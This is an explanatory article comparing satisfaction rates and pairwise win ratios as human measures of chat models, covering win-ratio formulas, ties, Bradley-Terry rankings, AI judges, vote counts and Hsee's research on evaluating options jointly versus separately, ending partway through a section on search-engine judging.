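# Satisfaction rate and pairwise win ratio as human measures of chat models

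## What are a satisfaction rate and a win ratio?

A satisfaction rate and a win ratio both summarise people's opinions of a chat model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers written requests in ordinary language. To get a satisfaction rate, people read a model's answers one at a time and say whether each is satisfactory. To get a win ratio, they read two answers to the same request, usually from different models, and say which is better. Companies quote these numbers when they launch a model, and researchers use them to rank models. The same models can rank in opposite order on the two measures, so a reader needs to know which one a company has quoted and how the company calculated it.

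### Why people rate chat models

A computer can mark a multiplication problem by checking the reply against the one right answer. Many requests, such as those for a wedding speech or advice on how to talk to a landlord, have no such answer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of logged conversations, found that writing was the largest topic at 33.17%. Self-expression made up 16.73%, practical guidance 14.73%, and technical help, where a test can often check the reply, 8.97%. Practical guidance has a larger share worldwide, at 28.8% in the OpenAI figures that the study uses for comparison.

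Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Chatbot Arena* that they built a public website where visitors vote on models partly because, for many complex tasks, a definitive correct answer is hard and sometimes impossible to establish. Developers face the same problem in training. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes how ByteDance sorted the training problems for a reasoning model into two groups. The "verifiable" group held mathematics with known answers, programming tasks with tests, and logic puzzles. The "non-verifiable" group held creative writing, translation and role-playing, for which the company relied on human preference instead.

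Raters can like wrong answers, so their opinions are a poor substitute for an answer key. For questions without an answer key, though, there is often little other evidence of a response's quality.

### One answer at a time

Suppose someone types, "I have a free Saturday in Lisbon with two children. What should we do?" Two models both suggest the aquarium in the morning, the cable car along the river after lunch, and ice cream on the way back. The first gives this plan in three plain sentences. The second opens with "What a lovely way to spend a Saturday!", sets the plan out under bold headings with an emoji beside each stop, and ends by wishing the family a magical day.

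For a satisfaction rate, a rater sees the request and only one of these answers, then marks whether the answer is satisfactory, yes or no. Suppose one rater marks yes for the plain answer and another marks yes for the decorated one. Each model is then credited with one more satisfactory answer, and the tally doesn't record how the answers differ.

The satisfaction rate is the share of a model's answers that human raters mark as satisfactory rather than unsatisfactory. If raters approve 430 out of 500 answers, the rate is 86%. Some studies call it acceptability or usability.

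This form of judgement is close to ordinary use because users typically deal with one response at a time, as Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UXBench*, a set of test cases drawn from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. They chose a yes-or-no label because it matches the like and dislike buttons that users already have. Very few users press the buttons, with only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions. So the team trained a language model on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked, and used it to predict the verdict on new ones. Their "Good%" is the share of answers that the trained model passes. It is calculated like a satisfaction rate, but from a model's predictions instead of users' verdicts. The best of 26 models reached 57.1%. The test requests were chosen because an earlier answer had drawn a complaint or a dislike, so this figure is a poor guide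 to how the same model does on an average day.

Other studies report measures similar to the satisfaction rate. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts users' reactions to answers from 20 models into categories, and explicit affirmation accounts for 55% to 82% of the reactions, depending on the model. Li and Wu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, count failures instead. In their test of a system that plays fictional characters, the share of bad replies fell from 14.00% to 4.94%, which leaves 95.06% "non-bad". This is a lower standard than satisfactory, because a reply counted as bad only if it contained a confirmed error, such as contradicting the story so far. A reader's dislike of the style did not count.

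### Two answers side by side

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the Lisbon request with both answers side by side, without model names, and decides which answer is better. One rater may choose the decorated version because its headings make the day easy to follow on a phone. That gives the second model a win and the first a loss, although both answers passed when rated separately. Another rater may find the emoji tiresome and vote the other way, and a third may consider the plans the same and call a tie.

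Chatbot Arena made pairwise comparison familiar. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better one. Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting until they can pick a winner, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because it is hard to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard, and they don't need a shared scoring standard to pick the better of two answers.

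### Four formulas under one name

Pairwise comparisons give a model some number of wins (W), losses (L) and ties (T). Researchers combine these into a single figure in at least four ways, and have called each one a "win ratio" or "win rate". Here are the four for a model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Value if the models are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio, ties left out | W/(W+L) | 50/80 = 62.5% | 50% |
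| Half credit for ties | (W+T/2)/(W+L+T) | 60/100 = 60% | 50% |
| Wins over all comparisons | W/(W+L+T) | 50/100 = 50% | 40% with these 20 ties |
| Net preference | (W−L)/(W+L+T) | 20/100 = +20 points | 0 |

All four formulas are in use. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) uses the first, and *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) uses the second. Net preference is common in search engine testing, where annotators mark one result "Good", "Same" or "Bad" against another. *Improving Topic Relevance Model by Mix-structured Summarization and LLM-based Data Augmentation* (2024) subtracts the number of "Bad" marks from the number of "Good" marks and divides by the total number of marks. The plain term "win ratio" suits the first formula best, and it has that meaning below unless another formula is given with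 it.

The third formula is the most confusing because its break-even point depends on the number of ties. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) compares two systems that write replies to customers' reviews. On positive reviews, the new system won 32.0% of the judgements against GPT-4, tied 45.3% and lost 22.7%. The new system was ahead, with a win ratio of 58.5% and a net preference of +9.3 points, even though a "win rate" of 32.0% looks like a loss.

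Half credit and net preference give the same information on different scales. The half-credit figure is always 50% plus half the net preference, so a net preference of +20 points becomes 60%. The win ratio makes a lead look larger because it leaves ties out of the denominator, and this effect grows with the number of ties. When there are no ties, the first three formulas give the same number.

Li and Wu report the raw counts for their system, which had 294 wins, 187 ties and 119 losses. From these they calculate that it won 49.00% of all comparisons, 64.58% with half credit for ties, and 71.19% of decisive comparisons, and that its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 29.17 percentage points. In their abstract, they lead with the 71.19% and say that it covers only decisive judgements. Without that qualification, a reader could easily think that the raters preferred the new system in seven out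 of ten comparisons, when they did so in fewer than half.

The 2022 dialogue study had raters vote after every turn of a conversation, and it also calculated two less common versions of the win ratio. The "squared" rate is x²/(x²+y²), where x and y are the numbers of turns a model won and lost. The winner-takes-all rate counts the whole conversation as a win for whichever model won more turns. For a model that won five turns and lost three, the plain ratio is 62.5%, the squared rate is 73.5% and the winner-takes-all rate is 100%.

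### ByteDance's "win ratio of 8.0%"

*Seed1.5-Thinking*, ByteDance's report, is the clearest case of a missing formula. Experts compared ByteDance's model with DeepSeek R1 on tasks such as creative writing, and the report presents "an overall win ratio of 8.0%" as a sign of superiority. This ratio is presumably not W/(W+L), because the model would then have lost 92 of every 100 sessions that weren't ties.

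In the abstract's more helpful wording, the model surpasses DeepSeek R1 "by 8% in win rate", which is a gap between two models and therefore a net preference. The experts marked each full session as a win or a loss, with no mention of ties, so a lead of 8 points means about 54 wins and 46 losses per hundred sessions, or an ordinary win ratio of 54%. The phrase could also mean 8% more wins than DeepSeek R1 had, which gives a win ratio of about 52%. The lead is modest under either reading. The report gives neither the formula nor the number of sessions, so readers can't tell which reading is correct or how much of the lead might be due to chance.

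The introduction has a third version, "an 8.0% overall rise in users' positive feedback". The judges were a panel of experts, and their verdict on each session was a win or a loss against another model, though the phrase sounds like a satisfaction rate that went up by eight points. The experts also scored each round of conversation from 0 to 4, judging each answer by itself, but ByteDance shows those scores separately in a chart.

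### From pairs to a ranking

A site with fifty models can't put every pair in front of enough voters, and a model that mostly met weak opponents would have a flattering win ratio. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per model. If model *m* has the score ξ<sub>m</sub> and model *n* the score ξ<sub>n</sub>, the probability that *m* beats *n* is

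$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_n - \xi_m}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and compute the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Equal scores give a win ratio of 50%, and a difference of about 0.51 gives 62.5%. If A leads B by that much and B leads C by the same amount, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 73.5% of decisive comparisons, even if no voter has compared them. The prediction assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength against every opponent. The scores also reflect whatever swayed the voters.

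### Style, substance and the AI judge

The two Lisbon answers had the same substance but differed in style. Style is how an answer is presented, including its length, formatting, tone, emoji and flattery. Substance is whether the answer is correct, complete and well reasoned, and whether it does what the user asked. Hong and colleagues looked at cases where two models got opposite verdicts on the same request and found that the opening sentence was often a key factor. "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" did better than the stiffer "Thank you for pointing that out. My previous response contained an error", although both admit the same mistake. These verdicts came from the trained model, so they are only indirect evidence of human taste. A vote for the better answer reflects both style and substance, and some leaderboards try to separate the two afterwards with a statistical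 adjustment called style control.

Many published win ratios come from an AI judge, which is a language model used in place of a human rater. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the pairwise form, in which the judge receives one prompt and two outputs and predicts which output a human user would prefer. This is far cheaper than paying people, and sometimes it works tolerably well. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human raters agreed with two AI judges in 59.0% of ratings on average, while two humans agreed with each other in only 47.4%. But the humans called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one judge did so in 7.4% of pairs and the other in 0.6%. Using a judge that almost never calls a tie changes the result of every formula that includes ties (T).

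AI judges can also be badly wrong. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and an AI judge read pairs of short stories, one of each pair by a model that reasons before it writes. The people preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. Hong and colleagues also found favouritism. Two frontier models, acting as judges, gave models from their own families win rates of 75% to 84%, though a third marked its own family down. An AI judge's win ratio is therefore a forecast of human opinion, and researchers have to check it against human votes before using it in their place.

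### A current example

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, shows how companies use these numbers now. The launch announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, states that people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind side-by-side tests. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes the method. Raters worked through 1,276 tasks in English, some written by experts and some taken from the logs of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. For each task, they first checked each answer separately and noted no, minor or major issues on five points. They could use a search engine to check facts. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

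MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of comparisons against Sonnet 4.6, tied 6% and lost 45%, for a win ratio of 52.1% and a net preference of +4 points. On the seven-point scale, which Microsoft scored from −1.5 to 1.5, its average was 0.07 with a margin of error of 0.06, so its lead was barely larger than the margin. Against Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6, it won 43%, tied 5% and lost 52%, for a net preference of −9 points. The launch announcement omits this comparison, although it mentions Opus 4.6 on a programming test where MAI-Thinking-1 does about as well. On a page for customers of its Azure cloud service, Microsoft describes the result against Sonnet as "parity", which is arguably the fairer description of a four-point lead. That page also gives a slightly lower mathematics score than the report, so it may refer to another version of the model.

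MAI-Thinking-1's small lead over Sonnet came from two of the five separate checks. It was ahead by 0.11 on conciseness and relevance (on a scale from −1 to 1) and by 0.08 on style and tone. The two models were level, within the margin of error, on factuality, completeness and following instructions. MAI-Thinking-1 also beat Opus 4.6 on conciseness and tone, but it fell slightly behind on facts and instructions and lost overall, so the raters did not simply prefer the tidier answer.

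Microsoft AI could have calculated something like a satisfaction rate, since its raters marked the faults in every answer before choosing between the two. But it published only the differences between the models on those checks, not the share of each model's answers that was free of major faults.

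## Why can the two numbers disagree about the same models?

A satisfaction rate measures how often a model's answers are good enough, and a win ratio measures how often they are better than another model's. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Raters' inconsistency adds to the confusion, but the two numbers can disagree even if every rater is consistent.

### A reversal in 100 prompts

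Suppose a rater judges models A and B on the same 100 prompts, never changes their mind, and always prefers a satisfactory answer to an unsatisfactory one.

| Prompts | A's answer | B's answer | Side-by-side result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | A wins 65, B wins 5 |
| 25 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | B wins 25 |
| 5 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | 5 ties |

A wins 65 of the 100 comparisons and loses 30, for a win ratio of 68% and a net preference of +35 points. But A's answers are satisfactory on only 70 prompts, and B's on 95. Each developer could truthfully advertise a favorable result, because the rater preferred A more than twice as often as B, but A failed six times as often.

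The numbers can disagree because they give different weight to the same prompts. On the 65 prompts that A wins, both answers pass, and A's advantage may be no more than a clearer layout. On the 25 where only B passes, the user of A gets nothing usable. A win ratio counts each of these prompts as one win, but A's 65 wins don't affect the difference between the models' satisfaction rates.

A consistent rater limits how far the two numbers can diverge, because B wins every prompt where only its answer passes. A 25-point lead in satisfaction therefore guarantees B at least 25 wins per 100 prompts, so A can win at most 75. If the satisfaction gap is below 50 points, the less satisfactory model can still win more comparisons than it loses.

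### A threshold model

A simple model shows what each number depends on. Suppose the rater gives every answer a quality *u*, which covers everything the rater cares about, including style. An answer is satisfactory if its quality exceeds a threshold *t*, and in a comparison the answer with the higher quality wins. Then

$$\text{satisfaction rate of A} = P(u_A > t), \qquad \text{win ratio of A over B} = P(u_A > u_B)$$

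Suppose the quality of each model's answers varies from prompt to prompt in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. If B averages 1.5 and A averages 1.8, their satisfaction rates are 93.3% and 96.4%, a difference of only 3.1 points. Most answers from both models are already well above the threshold, so improving them changes few verdicts.

The win ratio also depends on the correlation between the two qualities, ρ, which is high when the prompts that A answers well are also the ones that B answers well. With averages μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub>, and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point,

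$$P(u_A > u_B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

A wins 58% of comparisons if the qualities are independent (ρ = 0) and 75% if they correlate at 0.9. Each model's satisfaction rate and the average difference in quality are the same in both cases. The higher win ratio only means that A's small lead is more consistent across prompts.

So far A leads on both measures, and in this statistical model it always will if the two spreads are equal. The measures can disagree when one chat model's quality varies more than the other's. If the averages stay at 1.8 and 1.5 but A's standard deviation is 2, A produces more superb answers and more terrible ones. Its satisfaction rate falls to 82%, well below B's 93%, yet it still wins 55% of comparisons if the two models' qualities are independent.

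When the spreads are unequal, the ranking by satisfaction also depends on how strict the raters are. If they raise the threshold to 2.5, which is above both models' average, A satisfies them 36% of the time and B 16%. The win ratio is still 55% because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Nearly identical models

As the correlation approaches 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a model with even a tiny advantage wins almost every time. At a correlation of 0.99, A's lead of 0.3 gives it a win ratio of 98%.

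This matters most when a developer compares two versions of one model. Their answers contain mostly the same facts and mistakes, so on many prompts raters have no difference in substance to judge. If the new version opens each answer with a friendlier sentence that raters slightly prefer, that preference decides most of the votes, but it makes hardly any unacceptable answers acceptable. In the threshold model, a lead of 0.05 with a correlation of 0.999 produces a win ratio of 87%, while satisfaction rises only from 93.3% to 93.9%.

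*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases. In the first, two answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. In both, raters would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance. A very high win ratio shows that raters agree on which answer is better, but the improvement may still be trivial.

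### What a tie hides

In the 100-prompt example, the five ties were between bad answers. If they had been between good answers, A's win ratio would still be 68%, but the satisfaction rates would be 75% and 100% instead of 70% and 95%. More ties make the satisfaction rates harder to infer from the win ratio. If 40 of 100 comparisons are ties, each model could have anywhere from 0 to 40 satisfactory answers among them.

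Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, avoids this problem by offering a separate "both are bad" vote. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses a public release of 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025, which records the two kinds of tie separately. All four formulas for combining wins, losses and ties lose this distinction because they count both kinds as a single T.

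Rating systems borrowed from chess move two models' ratings closer together after a draw because they assume, as people often do, that a tie is a sign of equal strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, of which roughly 30% to 40% were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates after draws improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the draws still had to be predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

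Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A draw therefore often means that the question was easy and both models got it right. However, the results don't show how many draws were between two bad answers, because all draws are counted together.

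Other evidence does connect ties with closeness between models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that ties concentrate in pairs of models with nearly even results. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found that an AI judge scored a model and a near-copy of it equally on 12 of 14 prompts, but tied on only 2 of 20 when the rival was deliberately unhelpful. Sood's samples are small, and the judge was not human. Still, the findings may be compatible, because two models with the same rating can write very different answers, while a near-copy writes much the same answer as the original and gives a judge little reason to prefer either.

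Ties also affect the win ratio. Some rating systems include a draw margin, a difference in quality too small to produce a winner. If the threshold model has a margin of 0.5, with A's lead at 0.3 and the correlation at 0.9, A wins about 33% of comparisons, loses 4% and ties the rest. The margin lowers A's net preference from +50 to +29 points but raises its win ratio from 75% to 90%, because it turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into ties, which the ratio excludes.

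### The opponent matters

A satisfaction rate is a win ratio against an imaginary opponent whose every answer is exactly at the threshold for satisfaction. A win ratio changes with the opponent, so the two numbers can disagree just as win ratios against two real opponents can.

In the earlier version of the threshold model where every spread is 1, A beats B 75% of the time. Suppose a third model, C, has an average of 1.4, slightly worse than B, and its quality is independent of the other two. A beats C in only 61% of comparisons. A beats B more often because the two are so alike, but someone who saw only A's two win ratios would conclude that C is stronger than B. The Bradley-Terry model would also be wrong here. B beats C 53% of the time, and combining that with A's 75% over B, the formula predicts that A will beat C 77% of the time instead of 61%.

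Many automated tests compare every model with one fixed opponent, known as a baseline or anchor, and have an AI judge pick the winner. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models from 2024 and earlier 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

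In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did a similar study with 22 newer models and found that the strongest, OpenAI's o3, made the worst anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. The ranking against o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from comparing all possible pairs, while the ranking against Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field, had a correlation of 0.96. An anchor that always wins can't separate the other models, just as a satisfaction threshold can't separate models if none of their answers reach it.

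Comparing every model with every other is more reliable, but the resulting leaderboard can still contradict the head-to-head results. Suppose A beats B by 52 votes to 48 and beats C by the same score, while B beats C by 70 to 30. A has beaten both rivals, but B has more wins in total, 118 to A's 104, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts B first. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this outcome in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. B ranks first because it beats a weak model by a wide margin. Whether that margin should count depends on what the ranking is for, so neither order is a mistake.

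The mix of voters matters too. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt and looked at the five pairs of models on which the languages disagreed most. For these pairs, two language groups picked at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked, favour different models 42% to 47% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against the stronger Opus 4 Thinking in other languages than in English. A satisfaction rate also depends on who votes, so two companies that survey different people could get opposite rankings even with the same measure.

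### Cycles

Pairwise results can form a cycle. Suppose one rater ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single rater can produce the same cycle by ranking the models in these three orders for three kinds of prompt, such as poems, recipes and tax questions.

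Pairwise results can form a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is now usually called the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who formalised it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Satisfaction rates can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be ranked, allowing for ties. When pairwise results form a cycle, any ranking by satisfaction must contradict at least one of them.

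*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if preferences vary at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Votes on real models are far more orderly than random preferences, since most people agree that some models are better than others. In the early Arena votes that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines, GPT-4 beat every other selected model, though the results as a whole did not fit a single consistent order.

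Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured the size of the cyclic part using 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models. No set of strength scores could reproduce 4.2% of the variation in the results. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and a difference that large would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. The excess became weaker when he counted ties as half-wins, and no individual cycle stood out. Xu and colleagues also found no full cycles between whole models, as long as their AI judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Cycles are real, but they probably explain much less of the disagreement between the two numbers than erratic quality and similar opponents do.

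Xing also points out that a win ratio of 50% has two possible causes. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters don't notice, for example because the other has a subtle error in a fluent explanation. The satisfaction rate doesn't distinguish these cases either, since a rater who misses the error will probably pass both answers.

### The case for win rate as the proper measure

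Some researchers regard the win rate as the only sound way to use pairwise votes, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *Preference learning made easy*. A set of pairwise votes contains the prompts, the model's answers, an anchor's answers, and how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for any score based on this information.

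- **Preference-consistency:** With only one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, the score must go up whenever raters become more likely to prefer the model's answer.
- **Prevalence-consistency:** If the model answers in one way 70% of the time and in another way 30% of the time, its score must be the average of the scores for the two ways, weighted 70 to 30. The same goes for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchor answers.

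Any test is a mixture of cases with one prompt and two answers, so the conditions together leave only one possible form:

$$\text{score} = E[h(p)]$$

Here *p* is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer to the anchor's, *h* is any increasing function, and *E* is the average over prompts and answers. If *h*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the ordinary win rate.

A satisfaction rate meets the condition on mixtures but fails preference-consistency, because two satisfactory answers get the same score even when everyone prefers one of them. This criticism is fair, since once nearly all of a model's answers pass, its satisfaction rate can barely rise, even if the answers keep improving. But the theorem applies only to scores based solely on pairwise votes. A company that also asks raters whether each answer is satisfactory has extra information, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore it.

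The theorem also doesn't specify *h*, and the choice of *h* can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer model X to the anchor on every prompt. All raters prefer model Y to the anchor on half the prompts, and 10% prefer it on the other half, for an average of 55%. X has the higher win rate, but if *h*(*p*) = *p*², which gives more weight to near-unanimous wins, X scores 0.36 and Y scores 0.505. The theorem doesn't specify the anchor either. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best possible model is the same for every anchor, but the studies of baselines and cycles found that this assumption holds only roughly in practice.

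The most important gap is that prevalence-consistency weights prompts by how often they occur, not by how much the answers matter. In Whitfill and Slocum's main example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of B's improvements 0.2, A is much better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only votes for the better answer can always find the model that people would prefer overall.

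Researchers have proposed asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and have collected such figures for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The raters reported that this took only 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary vote. Two pairs that would each count as one win in a win ratio had recorded values of 6.34 and 0.13. In the first, the worse answer to a programming question was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In the second, both answers were accurate, but one was more formal and informative.

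A satisfaction rate would do better in the medical example, provided the rater recognised the dangerous advice and rejected it. Model A would pass on all three prompts and model B on two. But yes-or-no verdicts have a similar flaw, because a dangerous answer and a useless one each count as one failure.

Sood makes a more practical case for win rates, arguing that judges are often better at comparing answers than at scoring them. In his data, an AI judge gave the same score, 0.85, to 61% of 480 answers. The scores could separate acceptable answers from bad ones but could not rank the acceptable ones. A win rate also suits a company deciding whether a new model should replace its current one. Sood accepts that a win rate is not enough when the company needs an absolute guarantee, such as a safety threshold, because the new model could win most comparisons and still fail too often to release.

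### How many votes are enough?

Sometimes the two numbers only seem to disagree, because one test had enough data to detect a difference and the other did not. Suppose A wins 240 of 400 decisive votes, or 60%. If the models were really level, the standard error of the win ratio (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. A result of 60% is four standard errors from even, which almost never happens by luck.

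Suppose A gives satisfactory answers to 380 of 400 prompts (95%) and B to 370 (92.5%). This gap is also 2.5 points, or ten prompts. If each model answered a different set of 400 prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be noise.

If both models answered the same prompts, the strength of the evidence for a difference in satisfaction rate depends on how many prompts only one of them passed. Suppose only A passed on 20 prompts and only B on 10. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference. If only A passed on 10 prompts and B never passed alone, the gap is the same size, but the chance of a split that uneven is about 0.2%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two satisfaction rates. The weaker result doesn't show that people prefer A but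 are no more satisfied with it.

Small differences in win ratio need a lot of votes too. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of decisive votes, *n*, that a test needs for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the distance of the true win ratio from 50%. A win ratio of 60% needs about 263 votes, 56% needs 731, and 55% needs about 1,050. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes. If 30% to 40% of votes are draws, as in the Arena data, a test would have to collect 1,500 to 1,750 votes to get 1,050 decisive ones.

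Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive Arena votes. In six pairs (17.6%), the win ratio was within 10 points of even. The typical pair in this group would need about 500 votes to show a significant difference. He argues that when a smaller test finds no significant difference, the usual reason is too few votes, so the result should not count as evidence that the models are equally good.

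By Lee's formula, detecting MAI-Thinking-1's 52.1% win ratio against Claude Sonnet 4.6 would take about 6,000 decisive votes, while Microsoft's test had 1,276 tasks. The test's seven-point scale gives more information per comparison than a plain win or loss, but it may only modestly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, accounting for the strength of each preference cut the number of prompts needed to detect a 55% win ratio from 1,143 to 930.

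## Do people judge an answer differently alone and beside a rival?

The threshold model assumes that a rater sees the same quality in an answer whether it appears alone or next to a rival. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people often don't judge this way. They can prefer one of two options when they see both together and the other when they see each alone. If chat raters do the same, a satisfaction rate and a win ratio can disagree because raters' opinions of the answers change between the two tests.

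### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 college students to imagine being music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The rest saw only one, and Hsee told them it was the only one in the shop.

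Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. When each student saw only one, the smaller, like-new dictionary drew higher offers. This latter difference was weak by itself, since chance would produce one as large about 10% of the time, but the shift between the two conditions was far too big to be luck. Both groups answered in dollars, so a change of scale can't explain the shift.

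Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see a second one, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. He calls the number of entries hard to evaluate independently and the condition of the cover easy to evaluate independently. People who see only one option rely mostly on the attributes that are easy to evaluate, and they give the harder ones more weight when they can compare options.

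He tested this with two CD players. One had less distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had more distortion and held 20. Most of the 202 students had no idea whether a distortion figure of 0.01% was good. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
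|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range, from best to worst | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range, from best to worst | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

People who knew the range could judge an option without a rival to compare it with, and the reversal disappeared. A doctor reading a chatbot's list of a drug's side effects already knows what a full list contains, but a lay rater may notice the gaps only when another answer lists more. If Hsee is right, judgements made alone and beside a rival should differ less when the raters are experts.

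In another experiment from the 1999 review, students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score from a test they had never heard of. Students who knew only that the average score was 1,250 gave 4.56 for a score of 1,100, 4.71 for 1,200, 6.40 for 1,300 and 6.84 for 1,400. They were mostly sorting applicants into above and below average, which is close to a yes-or-no verdict. Students who knew the best and worst possible scores made much finer distinctions, with ratings from 3.04 to 8.30. A satisfaction rater who has only a rough idea of a normal chatbot answer is in the same position as the first group.

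People judging one option at a time can value a smaller amount above a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one cup of ice cream valued an overfilled cup with 7 ounces above an underfilled cup with 8 ounces, while people who saw both valued the 8 ounces more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments from that paper and called the replication mostly successful. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference summary of the replication with 403 participants, reports that the preference for less appeared in every study. The evidence that people choose more when they see both options was weaker.

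### Which judgement should count?

The dictionary experiment seems to favour comparison, since a music student presumably needs the entries more than an intact cover. But comparison can make people care about differences that won't matter to them later. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see options side by side overestimate how much a difference in quantity will affect their happiness, because in real life they will experience only one of the options. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the paper's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), with mixed results overall. According to the replication record for *Distinction Bias*, people in the first experiment who saw the options together did overestimate the difference in happiness between, for example, selling 80 and 160 books.

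Chatbot users usually see only one answer too, so a pairwise rater may reward a difference that users would never notice. But those users may also miss an important omission. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

Few chat raters judge an answer in isolation. Hsee and colleagues describe a continuum between judging options separately and judging them side by side, because someone who evaluates options one after another may remember the earlier ones. A rater who has marked 200 answers in an afternoon can compare the next one with those, and most users have tried more than one chatbot.

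### Is comparing easier?

Search companies had to choose between rating results alone and comparing them in pairs long before chat models. In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues had six experienced assessors at Microsoft judge web pages for 51 search queries. In one form, the assessors graded each page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. In another, they saw two pages and picked the better one. They couldn't call a tie, but they could mark a page as bad.
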